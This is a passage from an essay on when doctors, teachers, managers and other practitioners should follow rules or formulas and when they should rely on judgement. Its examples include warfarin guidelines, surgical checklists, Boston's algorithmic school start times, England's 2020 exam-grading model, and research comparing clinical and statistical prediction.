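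Medicine allows a better test, because researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed the procedure. Atrial fibrillation is a common irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. Blood thinners such as warfarin reduce this risk but can cause dangerous bleeding. From 2006, American guidelines based the decision to prescribe them on the CHADS2 score. Doctors give a patient one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke. A higher score makes the case for treatment stronger.

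Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, followed nearly 5,800 doctors and 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the US veterans' health system between 2002 and 2013. They searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the guideline's risk score, to distinguish doctors who didn't know the guideline from those who knew it but departed from it. Before that first mention, doctors treated about half of their patients, almost regardless of the score. Afterwards, prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-risk patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-risk ones. Doctors who knew the guideline still departed from it in more than 40% of cases.

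The researchers then used data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much warfarin would reduce each patient's risk of stroke. Treating everyone would have prevented 409 strokes a year per 10,000 patients. The doctors treated 49.8% of patients and prevented 49.4% of those strokes, or about 202, so they did no better than if they had chosen patients at random. Treating the same number of patients strictly in order of CHADS2 score would have prevented about 230. Choosing them using all the trial evidence on who benefits would have prevented about 247, 22% more than the doctors did.

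The trials gave no clear evidence about which patients warfarin harms most, and the calculation that makes these departures look like plain errors assumed that the harm was unrelated to the benefit. In *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (2025), Abaluck, Agha and colleagues drop this assumption and largely reverse their earlier conclusion. They find that the patients who stand to gain most from warfarin also tend to have a higher risk of bleeding before they take it. The veterans' average bleeding risk was 5.0%, against 2.7% in the trials.

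Two invented patients show why this matters. Warfarin would cut Ann's risk of stroke by 6 percentage points and Bob's by 3. Without the drug, Ann has a 10% risk of a serious bleed and Bob has a 2% risk. The example assumes that a bleed is as bad as a stroke. If warfarin adds 2.4 points to everyone's risk of bleeding, Ann gains 3.6 points and Bob gains 0.6, so a doctor who can treat only one of them should choose Ann. But if it raises each person's existing risk by 40%, it adds 4 points for Ann and 0.8 for Bob. Ann then gains 2 points and Bob gains 2.2, so the doctor should choose Bob.

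If the harm is unrelated to the benefit, none of the doctors does better than strictly following the CHADS2 score. If it is proportional to the patient's existing risk, more than 90% of them do, and strictly following the score is worse than treating patients at random. The trials can't settle which assumption is closer to the truth, and nobody has managed to measure how the harm varies, so the same departures from the score could be mistakes or good judgement.

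Doctors do seem to take bleeding into account. Brunetti, Presta and colleagues (2025) think that doctors who leave patients untreated have probably often done so deliberately, because they doubt the benefit for people with a short life expectancy. Shah, van Walraven and colleagues point out in *Overestimation of anticoagulant benefit in patients with atrial fibrillation* that the guidelines also ignore the chance that a patient will die of something else first. But a deliberate decision can still be wrong. Doctors in the veterans' system differed widely in how readily they prescribed, and they can't all have been right about similar patients.

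A practice that began for a sound reason can also become a bad habit when circumstances change. Guidelines now recommend newer blood thinners over warfarin. epocrates' *ESC Congress 2026* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which the newer drugs reduced clots in patients at intermediate risk of stroke, without a clear increase in major bleeding. A doctor who leaves such patients untreated because warfarin harmed others in 2010 now has a weaker case for doing so.

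### Ticking the boxes in surgery

A surgical checklist prescribes much less than Taylor's instruction cards did. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges, and it leaves the surgery itself to the surgeon. In 2009, Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported results for about 3,700 patients treated before the checklist was introduced and 3,950 treated after, at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

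Ontario then had its hospitals adopt checklists. David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital started using one. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Neither study had a control group, so other changes could have produced or hidden an effect. A Norwegian trial by Arvid Haugen and colleagues, published in 2015, introduced the checklist to surgical specialties in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could have been chance.

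One explanation for Ontario's result is that staff didn't really use the checklist. The hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but the researchers had no observers in the operating rooms. The surgeon Lucian Leape made this argument at the time. He thought ticking boxes was easy and getting a team to stop and talk was much harder. If he was right, the hospitals recorded the prescribed work as done even when teams hadn't really done it. Ontario's patients also had fewer complications to begin with, at least on the measures used there, which may have left less to improve.

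### When to bake the cookies

Debbi Fields opened her first cookie shop in California in 1977, and ten years later the Mrs Fields chain had around 500. Her husband Randy built software to run them roughly as she had run the first one. Each morning a shop's manager entered the type of day, such as a school day or a holiday. The program used past sales to work out how many cookies the shop should sell each hour, how much dough to mix and when to bake. The manager entered the actual sales as the day went on, and the program revised the plan. If business was slow, it might suggest handing out free samples, as Debbi Fields had done herself.

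The program issued central instructions based on local data and a practitioner's own methods. It let a small headquarters direct hundreds of inexperienced managers. It worked poorly when earlier sales couldn't predict demand. A manager who had heard that three coaches of tourists were coming at four o'clock could bake for them in advance, but the program would register them only once they started buying.

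The company lost nearly $19 million in 1988 and closed dozens of shops, and in 1993 its lenders took most of the shares in return for writing off debt. But accounts of its decline mostly blame rapid expansion, borrowing and expensive leases in shopping centres, which were headquarters' decisions and had little to do with the baking schedule. Randy Fields later sold retail software to other companies, so some of them evidently thought it was useful. A comparison of similar shops with and without the planner would show whether it produced better baking schedules than their managers did, but nobody seems to have published one.

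### Telling an adaptation from a bad habit

People can learn the wrong lesson from experience even when they are paying attention. Suchman retells an observation from a science lesson in which children took turns at an experiment with two equivalent pans of water. One child failed with the first pan and another succeeded with the second. Word spread that the second pan was luckier, and soon nobody would use the first. Workplace customs can develop in the same way. Delivery drivers who leave the planned route may be avoiding a real obstacle or just following a similar superstition.

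Several questions help to tell the difference:

- Does the departure vary with the case? A doctor who withholds warfarin mainly from patients who are likely to bleed may have a reason. One who treats half of all patients whatever their condition probably doesn't.
- Did the person know the rule and what it was for? The pair at the photocopier had not consulted the instruction they departed from.
- Who gains from it? Skipping a step may suit the patient, or it may suit a nurse whose shift ends in ten minutes.
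- Would a colleague who knew the case, but not the decision, have done the same?
- How did things turn out, compared with similar cases in which people followed the rule?

Comparing outcomes is the most informative, but people can rarely do it from their own experience. Suppose a nurse gives 4,000 doses of medicine a year without checking identity bands, and one dose in 5,000 goes to the wrong patient as a result. She has about a 45% chance of making no such mistake all year, and could then honestly report that her way is quicker and has never caused a problem. An organisation that pools the records of a hundred such nurses would expect to find about 80 of these mistakes a year, provided that somebody noticed and reported them.

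### Learning from procedures and learning from logs

Developers can train software on an organisation's procedures or on logs of what its staff did. Suchman illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher John Searle. A man goes shopping with a list from his wife, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If all goes well, the two lists end up identical. But if the man comes home with pork chops instead of bacon, he can't fix the mistake by changing his wife's list, whereas a detective who wrote "bacon" by mistake can correct his own.

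A system trained on procedures, which are like the wife's list, can learn what ought to happen, including steps that people often skip, but it learns little about how to fit those steps to a particular case. A system trained to imitate logs, which are like the detective's list, learns what people usually do, including their shortcuts and mistakes. To distinguish good departures from the procedure from bad ones, it also needs outcomes or somebody's judgement of the result. For example, a model trained only on the CHADS2 guideline would not account for a patient's risk of bleeding, while one trained on the doctors' prescriptions might learn both their caution about bleeding and their indifference to the score.

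Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe AI systems that extract know-how from transcripts and eye-tracking of experts at work. Taylor likewise studied skilled workers, but he also compared their methods and kept the fastest. A model that only predicts what a typical worker will do next does not make that comparison.

Some logs record the prescribed procedure instead of what people did. The Chinese nurses, for example, used a formula to fill in transfusion times. A model trained on those times would learn the formula and output it as if it were actual practice.

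Suchman adds that even an accurate list leaves out how the man shopped, such as which aisles he went down and how he chose between brands. Neither list would show whether he bought pork chops because he misread his wife's handwriting or because the shop had run out of bacon.

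## Goals that leave out what people care about

The old man's dread of his stairs was already in the record, but the discharge software gave it no weight, so a better log would not have helped him. Most of the earlier cases involved missing information, whereas this software's objective left out something the man cared about. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the recommendation would still be wrong if every prediction were right. If so, the objective is at fault. Even if the software could predict with certainty that the man would never come back to hospital, it would still recommend sending him home to face the stairs.

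Sometimes an objective leaves something out because nobody measured it. If staff had never asked the man how he felt about going home, the designers could not have used his answer, and the remedy would be to ask him.

Designers may also use a poor proxy, which is the danger behind Nguyen's worry about metrics. Nevada used to treat all low-income pupils as "at risk". The New York Times' *Nevada Asked A.I. Which Students Need Help. The Answer Caused an Outcry* reports that the state switched to an AI system that weighed dozens of other factors, which cut the number of pupils classed as at risk by 200,000. Even a perfect forecast of which pupils will struggle would be a doubtful measure of who needs money, because a poor child may be keeping up only because of the extra help.

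The designers may also measure a value but let something else outweigh it. The man's dread changed the earlier calculation when the hospital counted it as two lost bed-days. If the hospital had counted it as one, it would still have sent him home. That might be the right decision if somebody in the emergency department needs the bed.

Outsiders often can't tell which of these has happened. In Boston in 2017, thousands of parents objected to a computer-generated school timetable, and the people involved still disagree about what was wrong with it.

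### Fifty fewer buses

Boston's public schools spent over a tenth of their $1 billion budget on transport, partly because parents could choose schools a long way from home. Staff worked out the bus routes by hand. The district held a competition to find a better method, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe their program in *From School Buses to Start Times*. It assigns pupils to stops within walking distance, then links each school's stops into trips that stay within the number of seats and a limit on riding time. Finally, it chains trips so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning.

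Earlier methods typically found the best trips for each school separately. But the trips that need the fewest buses for one school may finish too late for those buses to reach the next school. The MIT program keeps several sets of trips for each school and picks the combination that needs the fewest buses citywide.

It found routes that needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the manual routes. The district cautiously took 50 buses off the road in the first year and saved almost $5 million, while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Staff still had to adjust the routes. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* mentions that a 70-passenger bus can't easily make a U-turn, and that pupils who have been in fights need separate buses. But staff could correct such problems one route at a time, and few people would object to fewer buses if nobody had to walk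 or ride further.

### When 125 schools should start

A bus can serve several schools only if they start at different times, so changing one school's start time can raise the cost of serving others. Boston's start times mostly dated from 1990, when the district divided its schools between 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The policy was to rotate the times every five years, but the district never did.

By 2017 elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later. Only 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, against 31% of Black and 27% of Latino pupils, according to WGBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017). Among high-school students, 74% started before 8:00, although research links early starts to worse health and learning in teenagers.

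The MIT team's method gives each school a penalty for each possible start time, and each pair of schools a penalty for each pair of times. The program changes the times of one or a few schools to reduce the total, and repeats this until no such change helps. With several objectives, the total is a weighted sum:

total = w₁ × penalty₁ + w₂ × penalty₂ + …

The district chooses the weights, w₁, w₂ and so on.

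Working out full bus routes for every possible timetable would have taken far too long, so the team used a proxy for transport costs, based on how easily a bus could do one trip right after another. By itself, this proxy favoured timetables with too few schools starting early or late, which would have required more buses. The team could compare the proxy with the number of buses a timetable actually needed, and fixed the problem by adding a term that spread schools across the start times.

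Nobody had a similar check on what families wanted. The district had asked parents and staff to rate every start time between 7:00 and 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but people disagreed widely even within a single school. A small rise in average satisfaction could also require dozens of extra buses, so the district gave up on maximising the average rating. Instead, it aimed to start high schools after 8:00, let elementary pupils out before 4:00, give priority to schools with many special-needs pupils, and save money to spend in classrooms, and to do all of this equitably.

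The ratings were a poor proxy for the trouble that a new timetable would cause. The team rescaled them so that each person's favourite time scored 1 and least favourite scored 0. This put harsh and generous raters on the same scale, but it also gave the same weight to a parent who would lose her job over a 7:15 start and one who would merely find it annoying. The ratings also did not measure how disruptive a change would be. Parents who disagree about whether 7:30 or 9:30 is best may all have arranged their working lives around the present time. Response rates were also lower at schools with more disadvantaged pupils. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell from the survey whether parents' work schedules gave richer and poorer families different preferences.

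The method could have limited the disruption directly, because the team explored a penalty for moving a school from its current time. But the law professor Ellen Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review that the district's other goals took priority over "minimizing overall change in the system."

Suppose an elementary school now starts at 9:30, and a program chooses the start time with the fewest points. The current time gets 10 points, mostly for late dismissal, 8:30 gets 4 because buses are busy then, and 7:15 gets none. The district can add a penalty for each hour that the school moves, which can change the program's choice.

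| Start time | No penalty for moving | 2 points an hour | 4 points an hour | 7 points an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:15 | 0 | 4.5 | 9 | 15.75 |
| 8:30 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 9:30 (current) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the district counts disruption at 4 points an hour, the school moves to 8:30, and at 7 points it stays where it is. At 2 points it moves to 7:15, the same time the district would choose if it ignored disruption entirely. A parent who sees only the new time therefore can't tell whether the district forgot about her or decided that other things mattered more.

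### Two weeks in December

The Boston School Committee unanimously approved the new policy on 6 December 2017, and families learned their schools' new times the next day. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, an account of the project, the plan changed the start times of 85% of schools, with a median change of one hour, and would have saved another $12 million a year. The share of high-school students starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 from 33% to 15%.

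But 17 schools, most of them for younger children, would have started at least two hours earlier, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). Jovani Fox, a single parent, had a five-year-old daughter whose school would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. She told a public meeting that she would have to wake her daughter at five and pay for care from 1:15 in the afternoon until six (Dorchester Reporter, 2017).

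Under the plan, the Henderson School, where about 42% of pupils have special needs, would start at 7:15 instead of 8:30, although the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils. The family of one pupil, a three-year-old with a feeding tube, needed almost two hours to get her out of the house. Officials said they thought early starts would suit such pupils because the early buses were more reliable. Another Henderson parent was delighted that her three children would be home sooner, and many families of high-school students also welcomed the plan.

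Thousands of people signed a petition against the new start times, and on 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, abandoned them. In a letter that appears in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he admitted "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". Boston kept the new bus routes and the old, unequal start times.

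The district had consulted about 10,000 people and held 17 meetings. But Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a set of slides for the School Committee, reports that just over 300 people attended those meetings. Most of the others had filled in a survey, giving their opinions on start times in general before there was a timetable that showed their own school.

### What the parents were objecting to

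None of the district's main goals covered families' jobs or childcare, and many critics thought that the plan ignored them. But officials had heard about the problem, because the slides list a need for more care before and after school. The district could also see how much each school's times would change before it published them. It seems to have known how many minutes each school would shift and let other goals outweigh this, without measuring how the change would affect a family like Fox's. Chang's letter fits this explanation.

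The district's measure of fairness had a similar weakness. *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, also by Goodman and published in The Regulatory Review, reports that about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Previously, only 39% of white students had. But these figures include high schools. Among elementary pupils, the share starting before 8:00 would have risen to just under half in every group, so the plan would have made early starts more equal by giving them to more young children of every race.

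The Boston branch of the civil-rights organisation NAACP and two other groups argued in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times* that spreading the changes equally did not make them fair. Parents of colour more often had low-paid jobs with inflexible hours and could not afford extra childcare. Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* puts after-school care for two children at over $700 a month, about a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. An equal share of 7:15 starts would therefore have been much harder on some families than on others.

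Other people blame the way the district explained the plan. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Joi Ito says he co-signed a newspaper article criticising the city but changed his mind after meeting the MIT team. He thinks people would have considered the timetable an improvement overall if they had understood its goals. Few parents had realised that starting high schools later meant starting elementary schools earlier, according to The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018). Goodman argues that families should have been able to try out different priorities on the model while it was still a draft, and to contest the result. Better explanations might have persuaded people who stood to lose a little, but Fox would still have had to pay for childcare.

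Some evidence also suggests that people who benefited from the old start times were defending them. The MIT team showed Ito a photograph of the protesting parents, nearly all of them white, in a district where about 15% of pupils are white. Some families did stand to lose good start times. But a photograph of a meeting shows only who was able and willing to come, and a parent working an evening shift might have been just as affected and just as angry. Civil-rights groups that wanted high schools to start later also opposed the plan, as did teachers at a school in Mattapan that was to start two hours later, at 9:30.

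The algorithm found a timetable that largely met the goals it was given, although some press reports said it had "flopped". With different weights, it could have produced a timetable that changed school times less. Goodman's phrase "Politics killed the algorithm" is closer to what happened, but it suggests that politics began with the protests, when officials had already made a political choice by ranking sleep and savings above stability. Officials also learned from the protests about drawbacks of the plan that their survey had missed.

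### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The district could have surveyed a random sample of families, including contented ones who never came to a meeting. If people were mainly defending an advantage, opposition should be concentrated among families losing a popular start time. If disruption was the main problem, families whose start time would change a lot should object even if the new time was a popular one, especially if they would need to pay for more childcare. To test whether explaining the trade-offs changed people's opinions, the district could have shown them to a random half of the sample before asking what they thought.

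Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed that no school's start time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next. Running the model with that limit would have been another test. If the resulting timetable kept most of the gains in sleep and fairness, the two-hour shifts were unnecessary. Otherwise, Boston would have had to decide how much disruption a fairer timetable was worth. Nobody seems to have published the results of either test.

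Two of the MIT researchers later tried a different approach in San Francisco, described in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2025). Officials there explored the options themselves by ticking constraints in a spreadsheet, and could get a new timetable in tens of seconds, where Boston's program had needed half an hour. In 2021 the district changed the times of all 133 schools and saved more than $5 million a year.

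Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student's analysis of about 5,800 survey answers, found that satisfaction averaged 3.26 out of 5. Parents who got their first choice of start time averaged 4.09 and those who got their third averaged 1.84, so the result still mattered a great deal to families, however well officials had understood the options. State law also required later starts in San Francisco, and schools there were reopening after the pandemic, so many parents had to make new arrangements that autumn anyway. That may have helped as much as the spreadsheet did.

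### England's exam grades

In 2020, the government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For A-levels, which largely decide university places, the regulator, Ofqual, mostly replaced the teachers' grades with grades from a statistical model. The model used each school's results over the previous three years, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, to predict how many of each grade the school should get. It then assigned those grades in the teachers' rank order. An outstanding pupil at a school with no recent top grades was therefore unlikely to get a top grade.

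Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, because a forecast for three or four pupils would have been unreliable. This helped fee-paying schools, which more often have such classes. The model lowered about 39% of the A-level grades teachers had submitted. After four days of protest, the government withdrew it and gave pupils the higher of their teacher's grade and the model's.

Part of the problem was that the model made little use of what teachers knew about how good a pupil was in absolute terms. Many pupils also objected to a grade that depended on the work of strangers who had attended the same school. A perfect forecast of their exam results would not have answered that objection, because they would still have had no chance to earn the grade themselves.

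Ofqual had a reason for distrusting the teachers' grades. Teachers had put about 38% of A-level entries at A or A*, the top two grades, compared with about 25% in 2019. Even honest predictions can be too high overall. Suppose a teacher has ten pupils who each have a 60% chance of an A. She may reasonably predict an A for all ten, but only about six would get one in an exam. Ofqual had tried to keep grades comparable from year to year, and the government gave up that goal when it withdrew the model. People who had taken their exams in 2019 and waited a year to apply to university now had to compete with applicants who had been graded much more generously.

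## Whether experienced people judge better than formulas

Teachers in England knew things about their pupils that were not in Ofqual's model, yet they submitted far more top grades than pupils had earned in exams the year before. The argument for discretion assumes that practitioners notice relevant facts missing from the records and use them well enough to improve decisions overall. Psychologists have tested both assumptions, often by comparing experienced people with formulas.

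### Meehl's comparison

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, somebody thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and comes to a view. In statistical prediction, an equation or a table combines the facts, so the same facts always produce the same forecast.

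Meehl found about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, on outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein point out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas used only some of the information the clinicians had. The formulas were still more accurate in almost every study.

William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula was better in 63, the two methods did about equally well in 65, and the clinicians were better in eight. In most of those eight, the clinicians had more information than the formula. The formulas' advantage was largest for outcomes such as college grades, throat infections and suicide attempts. But their average advantage was only 0.12 standard deviations, according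 to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. So the formulas usually did as well as the clinicians or slightly better, and they are also cheaper.

Researchers could make these comparisons only where someone could build a formula. Kahneman and Klein note that this requires a trustworthy list of relevant facts, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that won't soon change. College grades meet these requirements well. We can learn little from the 136 studies about judgements that don't meet them, such as how a daughter's flu will affect one patient's discharge this week.

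### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the personality-test results of 861 psychiatric patients and asked them to say whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's answers from each patient's 11 test scores, without using the correct diagnoses. When he tested the equations on new cases in 1970, they were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

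People are inconsistent. A clinician may give a certain score a lot of weight on Monday and overlook it on Friday because she is tired. The equation applies her usual weights every time, so it avoids these lapses.

This can be written as a sum. Measure accuracy as a correlation with the true outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Then

accuracy of the judge = R × m + √(1 − R²) × d

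where m is the accuracy of her equation, R is the correlation between the equation's answers and hers, and d is the accuracy of her departures from it. Suppose m is 0.40 and R is 0.8. If her departures are pure noise, d is zero and her own accuracy is only 0.32. She catches up with her equation once d reaches about 0.13, because 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.13 is roughly 0.40.

So a practitioner's departures from her own habits don't have to be very accurate to be worth keeping. Most of Goldberg's clinicians didn't reach even that level of accuracy, but they had only the test scores to go on. A nurse at a bedside has other information, which could make her departures more accurate than theirs.

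Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, found in the 1970s that an equation can be useful without imitating a person's judgments. In one of his examples, the admissions committee of the University of Oregon's psychology department had rated about 110 graduate students when they applied. Dawes compared those ratings with what the department's teachers thought of the same students a few years later. The committee had seen whole applications, while his formulas used only a student's earlier grades, a test score and how selective the student's first college was.

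| Method | Correlation with teachers' later ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee | 0.19 |
| Equation imitating the committee | 0.25 |
| Best-fitting weights, tried on new students | 0.38 |
| Random weights | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |

Dawes set the random weights by chance, except that better grades always counted in a student's favour. For the equal weights, he put the three facts on a common scale and added them up. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee because it includes only students the committee admitted. Leaving out the applicants it thought worst of tends to lower its correlation. Still, if random weights do better than an equation built from the committee's own decisions, the equation's success probably has little to do with the committee's wisdom.

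Equal weights do well partly because the "best" weights from a small sample fit chance patterns in it as well as real ones. Using the wrong weights can also make little difference. If grades should count twice as much as test scores, and the two have a correlation of 0.5, a sum that counts them equally still has a correlation of 0.98 with the correctly weighted sum.

The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts should sometimes defer to a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old to calculate. Someone still has to know which facts to put into the formula, so several scholars have proposed that people choose the facts and use formulas to combine them. This is roughly what would happen if the nurse entered her worry score and the software weighed it.

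### The broken leg

Meehl also provided the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. An equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would abandon the 90% estimate without blaming the equation's designers. Broken legs are so rare that the designers' data may not have included one, and they could never have listed every event that might keep a professor at home.

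The death of the old man's wife is as easy to confirm as a broken leg, but a broken leg is almost certain to keep someone at home, while the effect of her death was too weak to change the recommendation.

Vaguer signs have to be very informative to overturn a confident forecast. A 90% chance that the professor will go out means odds of nine to one, so a sign makes staying in more likely only if it is more than nine times as common among professors who stay in as among those who go out. Looking tired at lunch is probably not that informative.

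Dawes, Meehl and the psychologist David Faust argued in 1989 that people who are free to make exceptions to a formula make too many. Suppose an equation predicts that all of a thousand professors will go to the cinema, but 100 stay in, ten of them with broken legs. A forecaster overrules the equation for those ten and for 40 others who looked tired or had a cough. About four of the 40 stay in, and the other 36 go to the cinema. She has corrected 14 errors and made 36 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 122.

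Goldberg found some evidence that people do this. A rule that added three of the test scores and subtracted two others classified 70% of the patients correctly. His 29 clinicians averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%. In a later experiment, he gave people the rule's answer for each patient and let them decide when to use it. They improved, but none matched the rule, so each would have done better by always following it.

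These people saw only the test scores, so they had no additional facts, such as a broken leg, that could justify an exception. The experiment is good evidence that people make exceptions without good grounds, but much weaker evidence of how they behave when they have relevant information the formula leaves out. Meehl himself advised overruling a formula very seldom.

### What experienced firefighters recognise

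Klein began with more admiration for experts. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues studied how fire crew commanders make decisions under time pressure. Most commanders considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two and compare them. A commander would recognise the fire as similar to others he had seen, and a suitable action would come to mind. He would then imagine carrying it out, adjust the plan if he foresaw a problem, and turn to another option only if he couldn't fix the first.

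One lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a small fire in the kitchen. The water had less effect than he expected, and the living room was very hot and strangely quiet. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor collapsed into the basement, where the main fire had been burning. He put his decision down to a sixth sense. Klein thinks the lieutenant had noticed that the fire didn't fit the pattern of a small kitchen fire, which would have been noisier and heated the living room less.

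Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that this kind of intuition is simply recognition, no more magical than noticing that a friend looks tired. Simon had helped study the same ability in chess masters, who take about a decade to learn 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and can then see a good move almost at once.

Nobody counted how often the commanders in the firefighting stories pulled crews out of sound houses, a weakness that Meehl's studies don't have. Researchers in Klein's tradition also tend to identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, but an expert can easily be much better than a novice and still worse than a formula. Meehl's followers instead compare experts with the best available formula.

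But the lieutenant had no formula to consult, and he didn't need to be right most of the time. If leaving the house means losing a few minutes and staying could kill four people, he should leave even when a collapse is fairly unlikely. Many false alarms would not by themselves show that his judgement was bad.

### Two conditions for trusting experience

Kahneman's early experience was the opposite of Klein's. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but learning this did not make him less confident about the next candidate.

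The two men set out to write about their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people can develop trustworthy intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some signs reliably predict what happens next, even if nobody can name them. People must also have a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because an unskilled hunch feels much the same as a skilled one.

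People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed to be good at spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

On their account, formulas do best in two kinds of setting. In the first, the signs are too weak for people to detect or use consistently. In the second, everything is so predictable that a person gains nothing by thinking and occasionally stops paying attention, as with the trains that run between airport terminals.

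A neonatal nurse looking for infection meets both conditions fairly well. Infections have early signs, she sees many babies, and a test result soon confirms or contradicts her suspicion. Her feedback isn't perfect, since a baby who gets antibiotics at once and recovers may never have been infected. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied intensive care nurses who could detect dangerous infections in babies before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but detailed interviews about particular babies produced a list of signs. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

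The same nurse might be bad at predicting which babies will be back in hospital next month, because she seldom learns which ones return. In a 1992 review of professions, James Shanteau listed nurses and physicians among both those who show expertise and those who perform poorly, depending on the task.

Shanteau put court judges only on the list of poor performers. An American bail judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, mainly by the risk that the defendant will fail to appear or commit another crime. Human behaviour months ahead is hard to predict from a file and a short hearing, and judges learn about only some of their mistakes. Suppose a judge jails 30 of 100 defendants, and 20 of those would have caused no trouble if released. She will never learn about these 20 mistakes, but if a defendant she releases commits a serious crime, she may read about it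 in the newspaper. A judge could spend 20 years on the bench and mainly learn to be cautious, so it isn't surprising that bail judges seem to treat noise as signal.

The manager of a cookie shop is somewhere in between. Demand varies regularly with the time of day, the weather and the school calendar, and she can count the leftover cookies at closing time. She learns less on days when she bakes too few, because customers usually leave without telling her what they wanted. A program that learns from sales has the same problem. She and the program can probably both forecast an ordinary Tuesday, though she might forget a school holiday that the program would account for. The three coaches of tourists are a broken-leg case, because she can confirm the booking by phone and the effect on sales will be large. Hiring is much harder to learn, because it takes months to find out whether a new assistant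 was a good choice, and she never sees how the applicants she rejected would have done.

### Actors with hidden circumstances

A practitioner with good judgement still has to notice the relevant fact. In *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010) tested this by sending actors to see 111 experienced doctors at 14 American practices. The doctors did not know which of their patients were actors.

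Each actor followed one of four scripts and dropped two hints, one about a possible medical complication and one about the patient's life. UIC Today's *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care* quotes Saul Weiner's example of a patient whose diabetes is out of control because he has lost his health insurance and can't pay for his medicine. Prescribing a higher dose would look correct on paper but wouldn't help him, and Weiner calls this a contextual error.

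The researchers varied what a doctor would hear if they followed up a hint. In some versions the answer revealed a problem that should change the treatment, and in others the hint turned out to be harmless. They then checked whether the doctor's plan was free of errors.

| What the hints concealed | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| No complication | 73% |
| A medical complication | 38% |
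| A complication in the patient's life | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

Doctors asked about 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the hints about patients' lives. Asking was usually necessary for a good plan but often wasn't enough, so some doctors must have heard about the problem and prescribed the standard treatment anyway.

These error rates do not represent ordinary practice, because the researchers used only four scripts and gave the doctors an opportunity to go wrong at every visit. Still, the doctors were sitting in front of the patient, could ask anything and had a hint about what to ask, and about half the time they did not take the opportunity to learn what the record left out. Being there gives a practitioner local knowledge only if she pays attention.

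When the important fact was in the patient's life, a standard plan that ignored it would have been wrong every time, so the doctors' 22% was poor but still better. The result therefore doesn't support letting software decide from the record alone. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* reports that, in 400 visits by actors, doctors who overlooked clues to such facts were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 a visit.

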